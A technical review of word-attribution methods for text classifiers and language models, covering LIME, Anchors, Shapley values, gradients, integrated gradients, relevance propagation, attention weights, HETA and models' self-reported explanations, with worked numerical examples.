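Two runs of LIME on the same text give slightly different scores because the samples are random. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, proved that the scores settle on fixed values as the number of samples grows. Their bound on the number of samples needed is very loose. It grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, and for 20 distinct words at the default width it exceeds 10^80. In their experiments, 5,000 samples were enough for the scores to cluster around the predicted values on texts of 29 and 35 distinct words.

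The kernel width is harder to choose, because more computation does not help. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their examples, the word "came" counts against the label at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2.

In the "great" and "superb" example, the kernel width determines how much LIME's scores differ from occlusion's. A narrow kernel gives nearly all the weight to texts with few missing words, and these rarely lack both "great" and "superb". For the logit of a long review containing both words, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give each word a LIME score of about 1.1 at the default width and 1.5 with a very wide kernel. As the kernel narrows, both words' scores fall towards 0.

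### What the coefficients converge to

For a long text and a wide kernel, Mardaoui and Garreau showed that the score of word j is roughly proportional to

E[f | word j present] − (1/d) Σ E[f | word k present]

where E stands for the average over LIME's shortened texts and the sum runs over all the other words k. A word therefore scores highly if the classifier's output tends to be higher when that word survives than when other words do.

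Mardaoui and Garreau also worked out LIME's scores for simple models where the important words are obvious. If a model outputs 1 whenever "food" is present and 0 otherwise, "food" scores 1 and every other word scores 0. If the model outputs 1 when a text contains either "food" or both "about" and "everything", all three words score well above the rest, and "food" scores highest. For linear models that use TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in a document but rare elsewhere, a word's score is about 1.36 times the product of its coefficient and its TF-IDF value. These results are reassuring, but none of the models considers word order, and the results don't show how LIME behaves with a BERT classifier when half the words in a review are missing.

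*Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) compares LIME with Anchors, a later method from LIME's inventors. Anchors searches for the shortest set of words that keeps the prediction the same at least 95% of the time when the other words are removed at random. Lopardo and Garreau trained logistic models on three sets of reviews, so they knew each word's true contribution. They then measured the overlap between each method's top words and the true top words, where 1 means the two sets are identical.

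| Reviews | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Yelp | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| IMDB | 0.94 | 0.22 |

The comparison favours LIME, because Anchors does not try to rank words. If a model needs either one particular word or two others together, Anchors reports only the single word, which is correct because that word is enough for the prediction. Anchors gave a stranger result on a classifier that requires both "very" and "good". For "Food is very very very very good!", it usually returned both words, but with a fifth "very" it returned only "good". Anchors removes each "very" independently with a probability of one half, so at least one survives 94% of the time with four copies and 97% with five. With five copies, keeping "good" alone therefore preserves the prediction often enough to pass the 95% threshold.

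Anchors is also poor at finding words that count against a prediction. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, showed that for linear classifiers it keeps only words that push towards the predicted label. For example, if a linear classifier labelled a review negative but counted an actor's name in it as positive, the name would never appear in the anchor.

### The Shapley value

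Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist, proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide a group's joint earnings among its members. For a text, the members are the n words, and the earnings v(S) are the classifier's output when only the words in the set S are present. Start with an empty text and add the words one by one in a random order, noting how much the output changes when word i arrives. The average of this change over all possible orders is the word's Shapley value:

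φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before i.

In the "great" and "superb" example, only the order of those two words matters:

| Order | Change from "great" | Change from "superb" |
|---|---|---|
| "great" first | 3 | 0 |
| "superb" first | 0 | 3 |
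| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Occlusion missed this effect because it measures a word's contribution only when that word is added last. The two Shapley values add up to 3, the logit that the words produce together.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, list the four axioms that single out the Shapley value:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the output for the full text minus the output for the empty one.
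- Symmetry: two words that make the same difference to every set of other words get the same score.
- Dummy: a word that never makes a difference scores 0.
- Additivity: if the output is the sum of two functions, each word's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

No other method satisfies all four axioms. The proof starts with functions that output 1 if every word in some set T is present and 0 otherwise. By the dummy axiom, words outside T score 0, and by symmetry and efficiency, the words in T share the 1 equally. Apart from a constant, every v is a weighted sum of such functions, so additivity fixes the scores for every other v. In the example, v is 3 times the function for "great", plus 3 times the function for "superb", minus 3 times the function for the pair. Each word gets its own 3 and half of the −3, which again makes 1.5.

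Because of this equal split, Shapley values don't distinguish two words that duplicate each other from two that only have an effect together. Suppose instead that the logit is 3 if "great" and "superb" are both present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are still 1.5 and 1.5, whereas occlusion now gives 3 and 3. Occlusion scores can add up to too little or too much, but they do distinguish the two cases. This limitation of Shapley values is why some researchers compute a separate score for each interaction.

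### Fewer runs of the classifier

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of words. According to the *Exact explainer* page in the documentation for SHAP, a widely used software library, this takes on the order of 2^M runs for M features, which is 1,048,576 for a 20-word sentence. An estimate can instead average over a random sample of the orders in which words are added. Each new order takes at most 19 more runs for a 20-word sentence, because the empty and full texts are the same in every order.

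Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found a more efficient route. They proved that LIME's regression yields exact Shapley values if one drops the penalty Ω, includes every subset and uses the kernel

π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where k is the number of words present and C(n, k) is the number of subsets of that size. For 20 words, a subset with one word present or one word missing has a weight of 0.05, while a subset with ten words present has a weight of about one millionth. The empty and full texts have infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match them exactly. LIME's kernel has no such constraint, so its scores need not add up correctly: the 1.1 and 1.1 in the example make only 2.2, not 3.

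KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's practical version, uses a sample of the subsets. It needs fewer runs than sampling orders does for similar accuracy. *FastSHAP* (2021) reports that KernelSHAP often still needs many runs, and proposes training a second model to estimate the Shapley values faster.

Grouping the words also reduces the number of runs. The SHAP library arranges a text in a tree of phrases and only considers orders in which the words of a phrase stay together. This gives Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who act in groups. With a balanced tree, the number of runs grows with the square of the number of words, so a 20-word sentence takes on the order of 400 runs. The groups don't always match the actual phrases. In the library's tutorial, *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, the library splits "painfully one-dimensional" into "painfully one" (−0.52)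 and "-dimensional" (−0.49).

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) reduce the number of classifier runs in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* by assuming that words interact mostly with their neighbours. L-Shapley calculates a word's Shapley value using only that word and the k words on either side. C-Shapley also skips subsets with gaps, so it runs the classifier only on unbroken phrases. Chen and colleagues proved that the average error is small if a word is nearly independent of distant words once the nearby ones are known.

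| Method | Runs for a 20-word sentence |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 21 |
| C-Shapley, phrases of up to four words | 74 |
| L-Shapley, one neighbour on each side | 80 |
| KernelSHAP, at four runs per word | 80 |
| L-Shapley, two neighbours on each side | 320 |
| Owen values, balanced tree | order of 400 |
| LIME, default setting | 5,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 |

Chen and colleagues gave every method in their tests a budget equal to the KernelSHAP figure. They removed the highest-scoring words and measured how far the predicted label's log-odds fell. L-Shapley did best on IMDB reviews with a simple network. C-Shapley did best by a wide margin on Yahoo questions and answers with an LSTM, where L-Shapley and KernelSHAP both did poorly. Chen and colleagues suspect that the LSTM used phrases longer than L-Shapley's three-word window.

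Restricting the window also changes the scores in the redundancy example. "Great" and "superb" are four words apart, so L-Shapley with one neighbour on each side never includes both in the same window, and each word scores 3. The total of 6 is too high, but neither word is overlooked.

### Cost and stability on language models

For language models, researchers often reduce the number of features before calculating attributions. *Shapley in Context* (2026) scores whole sections of companies' risk disclosures. These documents have five risk headings on average, and an exact calculation for five headings takes only 32 runs. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) has many more features. It uses KernelSHAP to measure the effect of 100 adjectives on 285 questions, with 200 subsets per question, which takes 57,000 runs per model. Including follow-up tests, the total for all five models was about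 1.4 million runs.

Estimates from small samples can be badly wrong even with few features. *SalaMAnder* (2025), which scores the mathematical expressions in a prompt, tested its sampling method on an example with eight expressions. The error was 62% with a sample size of 5, 45% with 15 and 12% with 25. It reached zero only at 35, where the sample included every combination. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) instead reduces the computation needed for each run, by keeping the unchanged start of the prompt in memory and by using smaller models.

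Language models usually sample their output, so the same prompt can produce different text each time. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, showed that this breaks the efficiency axiom. When the scores are summed, the output for each partial subset is added in some places and subtracted in others, and these terms cancel only if the output is the same every time. Storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it restores the axiom and reduces the number of model runs, but it also hides how much the model's output varies. A classifier that reads the probabilities of label tokens avoids the problem because it doesn't sample.

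Naudot and colleagues also tested a sliding window on GPT-4.1-mini, which suggested a diagnosis from 4 to 10 symptoms. With a window of three symptoms, the scores matched full Shapley values less consistently than the stored-answer version did, but more consistently than occlusion. Unlike L-Shapley, the sliding window method keeps everything outside the window in the prompt. In the review, the window would never remove "great" and "superb" together, so both would score 0, as they do with occlusion.

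### What a removed word means

The formula for the Shapley value leaves open how to run a classifier on a text with missing words. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three options:

- The single-reference version puts a fixed baseline, such as a mask token, in place of each missing word. The scores explain why the output differs from the output for a blank text.
- The interventional version fills the gaps with material from other texts, regardless of the words that remain, and averages the outputs. The comparison is then with a typical text.
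- The conditional version averages the output over texts that really do contain the remaining words. The scores describe what each word tells an observer about the likely output.

The choice between these versions can determine whether a search for shortcuts succeeds. Suppose reviews mentioning a certain actor are mostly positive, but the classifier ignores the name. Under the conditional version, the name gets a positive score because reviews containing it are more likely to get a positive prediction. Under the other two it scores 0, because changing the name never changes the output. The conditional version can therefore give a word credit for a correlation in the data even when the classifier doesn't use that word. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the conditional version, but KernelSHAP assumes the features are independent, which in practice gives the interventional version.

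The choice of baseline can matter a great deal. In the SHAP tutorial, a DistilBERT classifier gives "I like this movie." a logit of 5.16. Replacing "like" and "this" with mask tokens reduces the logit to 0.60, but replacing them with a single "..." reduces it only to 4.22. Together, the two words contribute either 4.56 or 0.94 to the logit, depending on what replaces them.

### Objections and replies

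In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue that neither way of filling the gaps is satisfactory. The conditional version assigns importance to features that the model ignores, and it requires a separate model of how the features depend on each other. The interventional version runs the classifier on inputs unlike any in its training data, and its behaviour on them may reveal little about how it handles real texts. They cite Slack and others, who built discriminatory models that appeared fair when explained with KernelSHAP because the models behaved differently on such inputs.

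They also object that duplicates change the scores. When a dataset contains two identical features, conditional Shapley values depend on whether we count them as one feature or two. Similarly, if a third word, "terrific", could also keep the logit at 3, each of the three words would score 1 instead of 1.5. An actor's name that appeared ten times could score 0.3 per mention, less than many ordinary words, although the mentions would still add up to 3.

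Kumar and colleagues also doubt that an average over all orders is the kind of explanation people want. They borrow an example about beetles that grow long wings at a certain temperature if they have either of two mutations. People would name the temperature as the cause, since it is necessary and neither mutation is, but Shapley values split the credit among all three. This objection is weaker than it looks, because for a beetle with both mutations, the temperature gets two thirds of the credit and each mutation one sixth, so the temperature still ranks first.

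*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) make a more formal criticism. They call a feature irrelevant if it appears in no minimal rule that guarantees the prediction, and prove that irrelevant features can score higher than relevant ones. A simpler example shows how an irrelevant feature can get a nonzero Shapley value. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two switches is on, and only the first is on. The first switch alone guarantees the output, so the second is irrelevant. But if a missing switch is treated as a coin flip, the second has a Shapley value of −1/8, because learning that it is off lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2 when the first is unknown. Whether −1/8 is a mistake depends on whether the explanation is meant to show what guarantees the output or what raises and lowers it on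 average.

Sarpong and Commey answer the critics by arguing that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they call the typical conflict "disagreement without error". Their example is a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), each input scores 0.5, but against (1, 0), the first scores 0 and the second scores 1. Both results are correct for their own baseline, so Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report such choices along with the scores. Kumar and colleagues discuss two proposals to change the method itself. Frye and others propose averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects, and Merrick and Taly propose letting the user choose the group of inputs for comparison.

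This reply works only if users know what the scores measure, and often they do not. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. They say Shapley values can help to investigate whether a model relies on spurious correlations, but cannot settle the question directly. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on an actor's name can get more informative scores by replacing missing words with a baseline and treating all mentions of the actor as one feature. The score then reflects what the classifier does without the name, though the texts still have gaps that no reviewer would leave.

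## Scores from gradients, attention and the model's own report

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values all run the classifier on texts with words missing. A developer with access to the network's internals can instead leave the text intact and calculate how a tiny change in each word's embedding would affect the logit. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) took this idea from computer vision and applied it to language.

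### From a list of derivatives to one number

Write x_i for the embedding of word i and g_i for its gradient, the list of partial derivatives of the logit with respect to each number in x_i. If the embedding changes by a small amount δ, the logit changes by about g_i · δ:

f(x with x_i + δ) ≈ f(x) + g_i · δ

*Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) derives gradient scores from a first-order Taylor approximation. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for all words at once, whereas occlusion needs a separate run for each word.

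In BERT, each token's gradient has 768 numbers, but a word score has to be a single number. There are several ways to reduce the gradient to a score, and they can give completely different results. Suppose embeddings have only three numbers, f is the logit for "negative", and the word "dull" has the embedding (0.5, −1, 0.5) and the gradient (0.6, −0.8, 0.2).

| Method | Calculation | Score of "dull" |
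|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.2 | 1.6 |
| L2 norm | √(0.36 + 0.64 + 0.04) | 1.02 |
| Mean | (0.6 − 0.8 + 0.2) / 3 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0.6 · 0.5 + 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0.5 | 1.2 |

The gradient's L2 norm is the fastest rate at which the logit can change as the embedding moves. It measures sensitivity and has no sign. With two classes, the logit for "positive" is −f, so its gradient is (−0.6, 0.8, −0.2), and the norm is again 1.02. "Dull" therefore gets the same score for both labels, and nobody can tell from the score which label it supports. The direction of fastest change may also lead to embeddings that belong to no real word. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) found that the words with the largest norms in a negative review of a Steven Seagal film were neutral, even in context. The scores could still be faithful, since the classifier may really have been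 sensitive to those words.

The mean has a sign, but positive and negative derivatives can cancel, as they do for "dull". It describes what would happen if every number in the embedding rose by the same amount, and there is no reason to care about that particular change. In an LSTM, one could reverse the sign of one embedding dimension for every word, along with the matching weights, and the means would change while all predictions stayed the same. The plain sum, one of the options in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020), is the mean times the number of dimensions, so it has the same fault. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) averages the absolute values instead, which prevents cancellation and ranks words exactly as the L1 norm does. Two papers that both report a "mean" gradient may therefore be using very different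 scores. Bastings and colleagues found that the signed mean was poor at finding planted shortcuts in BERT, while both norms did well.

Gradient × input has a clearer meaning. Setting δ to −x_i in the Taylor approximation replaces the word's embedding with zeros, which gives

f(x) − f(x with x_i = 0) ≈ g_i · x_i

The product thus estimates the word's occlusion score with a zero vector as the baseline, and it keeps the sign. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) points out that the product is also the derivative with respect to the word's entry in a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the word that is present and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary.

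*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) compared these scores on a review containing the word "questionable". The norms and gradient × input all gave the word a high score, but of the gradient scores only gradient × input showed that it counted against a positive label. LIME also showed this.

### Saturation

The estimate fails when the output is flat near the real input but not further away. Suppose the review "A dull, lifeless film" has a logit of 8 for "negative", with 6 coming from "dull" and 2 from "lifeless", which gives a probability of 0.9997. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a logit of 0 but only 0.00034 at a logit of 8. Gradient × input on the probability scale therefore gives "dull" a score of 6 × 0.00034, or about 0.002. Zeroing the word lowers the logit to 2 and the probability to 0.88, a drop of 0.119, which is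 about 60 times the estimate.

This kind of saturation doesn't change how words rank within a review, because the final sigmoid multiplies every gradient by the same factor. That explains why Bastings and colleagues found little difference between logits and probabilities for plain gradients and gradient × input. Saturation does distort comparisons between reviews, as it does with occlusion, and using the logit fixes this.

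Using the logit doesn't help if the flat region is inside the network. Take the earlier review in which "great" or "superb" alone was enough for a logit of 3. One network that behaves this way computes

f = 3 − ReLU(3 − 3a − 3b)

where a and b are the amounts of "great" and "superb", from 0 to 1, and ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With both words fully present, the expression in brackets is −3, so small changes have no effect. Both gradients are 0, and the two words get the same misleading zeros as they did from occlusion.

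### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get around flat regions by measuring the gradient at many points. They start from a baseline b, a set of embeddings that stands for "no information", and move in a straight line to the real input x. At a fraction α of the way, the input is b + α(x − b). The integrated-gradients score of word i is

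IG(i) = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ g_i(b + α(x − b)) dα

where g_i(…) is the word's gradient at that point on the path. In practice, the integral becomes an average over a number of evenly spaced points.

Each small step dα along the path changes the output by the sum of (x_i − b_i) · g_i dα over all words. Together, these changes must equal the total change from baseline to input, so

Σ IG(i) = f(x) − f(b)

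Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It is the counterpart of the efficiency axiom for Shapley values, and it provides a simple check, because the calculation needs more points if the scores don't sum to the expected total. The team found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of that total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

For the review "A dull, lifeless film", with a baseline whose logit is 0, the scores on the probability scale are as follows:

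| Method | "dull" | "lifeless" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.0020 | 0.0007 | 0.0027 |
| Occlusion | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.121 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.500 |

The probability rises from 0.5 at the baseline to almost 1, and only integrated gradients accounts for the whole rise. The method also gives "great" and "superb" equal credit. Along the path from the baseline to the input, the logit climbs to 3 by the halfway point and then stays there. Each word has a gradient of 3 in the first half and 0 in the second, so each scores 1.5, the same as its Shapley value.

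Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input, because that input is the smaller one all along the straight path from the baseline to the inputs. The Shapley values are 0.5 each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice somewhat subjective.

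"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" supports integrated gradients with axioms. If the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ too, that feature must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients violate this condition. Two networks that compute the same function must also get the same scores, however they are built. Many paths from baseline to input meet both conditions, but only the straight line always gives equal scores to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values.

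One test of the method revealed a possible shortcut. A network had to predict what type of answer a question called for, and most of the high-scoring phrases made sense, such as "how many" for a number. But in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", "charles" scored high for a yes/no answer. Replacing the name would show whether the network depended on it.

Scores averaged over many texts need more careful interpretation. In a Stanford course notebook, Potts (2022) applied integrated gradients to a film-review classifier and averaged the scores over neutral sentences that the classifier had labelled positive. The comma and the full stop had the highest averages, followed by "film", "fun" and "best". The average counts a word as 0 wherever it is absent, so very common tokens rank high. In one misclassified sentence, "No one goes unindicted here, which is probably for the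 best", "best" scored 0.43 and the comma 0.05.

### Which baseline for text?

A black image is a natural baseline for pictures, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings. They admit that a text of zero vectors isn't a valid input. Potts replaced every word with the padding token in a RoBERTa classifier but kept the special tokens at the start and end. Others use the mask token, the unknown token or the average of all embeddings. With any of these baselines, most points on the path lie between embeddings and don't correspond to any text.

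The choice of baseline affects the results. For BERT, Bastings and colleagues found that integrated gradients with a zero baseline was no better at finding planted shortcuts than gradient × input, which takes a single gradient. Using the mask token as the baseline usually improved the results when they used logits, and increasing the number of interpolation points from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. Completeness can't show which baseline is better, because the scores add up correctly for every baseline.

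### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides a unit's share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions, until the shares reach the words. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) extended the method to LSTMs, where gates multiply signals. Their rule gives the whole share to the signal and none to the gate. On a bidirectional LSTM that graded film-review sentences, LRP gave better results than a gradient-based method. *AttnLRP* (2024) adapted the approach to transformers by using a Taylor approximation for the softmax inside attention. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) reuse this softmax rule and note that it is stable but loses a little of the total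 score at each layer.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP depends on how a network is built. They construct two small networks, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), that give the same output for every input. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, but LRP gives each network different scores. This matters if word scores should describe only the link between text and label, but less if the goal is to learn how a particular network reaches its output.

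### The dispute over attention weights

Attention is the step in which a network mixes information from different words. For each word t, the network calculates a weight α_t and a value vector v_t, then sums α_t v_t over all words. The weights are positive, add up to 1 and need no extra computation, so many researchers have used them as word scores.

Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. As Lopardo and colleagues summarise it, the paper argues that faithful attention weights should correlate with gradient and occlusion scores, and that different weights should lead to different predictions. In experiments on several language tasks, the correlations were often weak, and Jain and Wallace could substitute very different weights without changing the prediction much.

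Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They largely accepted the correlation results but objected to the substitution test, because Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights without retraining the rest of the network. They instead trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. They then transferred the attention weights from both the original and the imitating networks to a simpler network that processed each word without context. The original weights worked better, which suggests that ordinary attention had learned something useful about the words. They concluded that attention can provide an explanation, though not the only possible one.

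In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue, without an experiment, that people who use attention as an explanation usually want to know which input words mattered for the prediction. Gradients, occlusion and relevance propagation were designed to measure this and take the whole network into account, so Bastings and Filippova see little reason to use attention for it.

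Lopardo and colleagues study a network simple enough to analyse exactly, with a single attention layer followed by an output layer w. With one attention head (one set of weights), the logit is the sum of α_t (w · v_t), where α_t is a word's attention weight and v_t is its value vector. Attention weights therefore leave out the part of a word's contribution that comes from its value vector. If "popular" has a weight of 0.6 and w · v_t is 0.1, it adds 0.06 to the logit. If "questionable" has a weight of 0.3 and w · v_t is −2, it subtracts 0.6. Attention ranks "popular" first and cannot show that "questionable" counts against the label. In their example review, attention also gave "popular" the highest score, but no other method did.

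They also derived the gradient for this network:

g_t = α_t [ Vᵀw + (w · (v_t − v̄)) Kᵀq / √m ]

The matrices V and K turn embeddings into value vectors and keys, and the network compares the query q with the keys to set the attention weights. v̄ is the average value vector, and m is the length of a key. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing what the word contributes, and the second is the effect of changing how much attention it gets. Because α_t multiplies both terms, gradients and attention will correlate to some extent, but the sign comes from the rest of the formula. Larger transformers have many layers, and after the first, the vector at each position contains information from other words. A high weight on a position in a later layer is therefore not necessarily a high weight on the word there.

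The correlation test also has a weakness, because gradient scores and occlusion can both be wrong, as with "great" and "superb". A method that disagrees with them may still be faithful. Lopardo and colleagues cite Neely and others, who reject judging a method by its agreement with others unless the right scores are known.

### What changes in decoder-only language models

In GPT-type (decoder-only) models, each token of the response has its own set of word scores. For classification, usually only the label token matters, and the logit difference a − b again replaces f. The instructions and label options in the prompt also get scores. In their tests on film reviews, Jantsch and colleagues removed tokens only from the review.

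The table compares several methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using two tests. The first replaces the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros, which should make the correct answer less likely. The second keeps only those tokens and zeroes the others, which should preserve the answer. Each entry is the gap between the two results, averaged over different numbers of tokens, so higher is better.

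| Method | Factual completion | Questions about a paragraph | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The top method is Jantsch and colleagues' own. It works backwards from the vector that represents the answer token and needs only one forward and one backward pass. The other rows are surprising given the older disputes. Average attention did better than integrated gradients on all three tasks, though only narrowly on reviews, and plain gradients were no better than random order on two of the tasks. Rankings established on LSTMs and BERT evidently don't carry over to Llama. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that the test is limited because a text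 full of zero vectors is unlike anything the model has seen.

### HETA

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, designed a method specifically for decoder-only models. It combines three quantities to score how much token i influenced the output token at position T:

score(i) = M(i) · [ β S(i) + γ I(i) ]

- M(i) is a gate based on information flow. It follows attention through the layers along paths that end at T, and weights each path by the size of the value vectors. The gates of all tokens add up to 1, and a token with no path to T gets 0.
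- S(i) measures curvature. It adds up the absolute second derivatives of the output token's log-probability that involve token i, and so captures how quickly the gradient itself changes.
- I(i) measures the effect of masking token i. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ P(v) log(P(v) / P_i(v)), where v runs over the vocabulary and P and P_i are the model's next-token probabilities before and after masking.

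Pramanik and colleagues set β and γ to 0.5. The Hessian, the full table of second derivatives, would be far too large to compute, so they estimate S(i) by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors of 1s and −1s. In one example, a story about a man who has to cut his own pizza, the method gives high scores to "pizza", "cut" and "knife" as reasons for predicting "slice".

The case for curvature is that gradients can vanish in flat regions. One example is the function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at the point (0, 0). The gradient is 0, and integrated gradients from a baseline of (−1, −1) also gives 0, yet raising x₁ to 2.1 raises the output to 0.1. This example is weaker support than it seems, because the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so there is no difference for integrated gradients to attribute. The second derivatives at (0, 0) are also 0, so the curvature term would miss the effect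 too. HETA also masks tokens, but only one at a time, so like occlusion it can overlook words that duplicate each other.

The best evidence for HETA comes from interventions inside the model. Pramanik and colleagues replaced the internal contributions of high-ranking tokens with those from a reference run and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. For GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the correlation between a token's rank and this drop was 0.78 for HETA, 0.53 for HETA without the gate, 0.49 for attention combined across layers and 0.41 for gradients. Results were similar for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

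Another of their tests is hard to interpret. They joined an irrelevant story passage to a science passage containing the answer to a question, then subtracted the share of the scores on the story from the share on the relevant science words. The two shares add up to at most 1, so the result cannot exceed 1. The reported values for HETA run from 4.25 to 5.10, so the calculation must have differed from the description. GPT-4o and GPT-5 chose the relevant words, and human experts who checked 200 examples mostly agreed with them. These labels show which words a reader would need, so the test is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

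HETA took 455 seconds to explain 1,000 GPT-J predictions with 512 tokens each. Replacing the second derivatives with squared gradients reduced this to 240 seconds, but a deletion-based measure of faithfulness fell from 0.61 to 0.52. HETA's scores also can't tell a developer looking for shortcuts which label a word favors, because the three quantities it combines are never negative. In the review "A dull film, though Eastwood is in it", HETA could show that "Eastwood" affected the label but not that it pushed the classifier away from "negative".

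### Asking the model

One can also ask a language model which words decided its answer. This requires no access to the network's internals and adds only a few tokens. But the model produces its reply by predicting text, and nothing guarantees that the reply reflects the calculation behind the label. A model trained on thousands of film reviews could give "dull" as the reason for a negative label whether or not the word affected that label.

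In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT classify the sentiment of film-review sentences and score each word's importance. They compared these scores with occlusion and LIME scores for the same model. In tests that removed high-scoring words, the self-reported scores did about as well as the other two, although the methods often disagreed about which words mattered. This result is weak evidence that the self-reported scores are faithful, because the tests could barely separate good scores from bad ones. ChatGPT tended to state its confidence in round numbers such as 0.75, and removing a word often left the number unchanged.

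Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested whether models' explanations of their predictions matched their behavior. If a model lists words as important, it should no longer be able to make the same prediction once those words are hidden. They applied similar checks to counterfactual edits and to redactions, in which the model itself blanks out the important words. For sentiment, the most faithful explanations were counterfactual edits for Llama 2, lists of important words for Mistral, and redactions for Falcon 40B, but no kind of self-explanation was reliable across models and tasks.

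A list can pass this check and still be incomplete. Suppose a classifier relies on both "dull" and an actor's name but lists only "dull". If hiding "dull" is enough to change the label, the list passes even though it leaves out the actor's name, which is the shortcut.

Experiments on step-by-step reasoning by Jiang and colleagues in 2026 showed that more recent models still misreport the influence of words. But single words in a chain of reasoning may be harder to report on than the words behind a sentiment label. If a name is the suspected shortcut, replacing it and running the classifier again is safer than asking the model whether the name mattered.

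## Negation and other words that act together

LIME can give the same word very different scores in two similar sentences. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) used it to explain two predictions by an LSTM that labelled the sentiment of reviews. The word "not" counted towards a positive label in a sentence containing "not bad", but didn't in one containing "not good". Each explanation was accurate for its sentence, but a reader who saw only the one for "not bad" might expect "not" to make other reviews more positive.

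The LSTM handled "not" correctly, because the word has little sentiment of its own and reverses the sentiment of the words it applies to. But a word score is a single number, so it cannot show that the effect of "not" depends on its neighbour. As a result, word scores can look the same for a classifier that handles negation and one that relies on a shortcut.

### Three classifiers that differ on "not"

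Suppose three classifiers give short texts the following logits for "positive":

| Text | Reversing | Counting | Ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| good | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| bad | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| not good | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| not bad | 1 | −5 | −2 |

The reversing classifier handles negation correctly. The counting classifier gives "not" a strongly negative value and adds it to the values of the other words. An NLI classifier may similarly treat "never" as a sign of contradiction. The ignoring classifier gives the same logit with or without "not".

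On "not good", the reversing and counting classifiers both give the correct label with the same logit. Occlusion also gives "not" the same score for both:

score(not) = f(not good) − f(good) = −1 − 2 = −3

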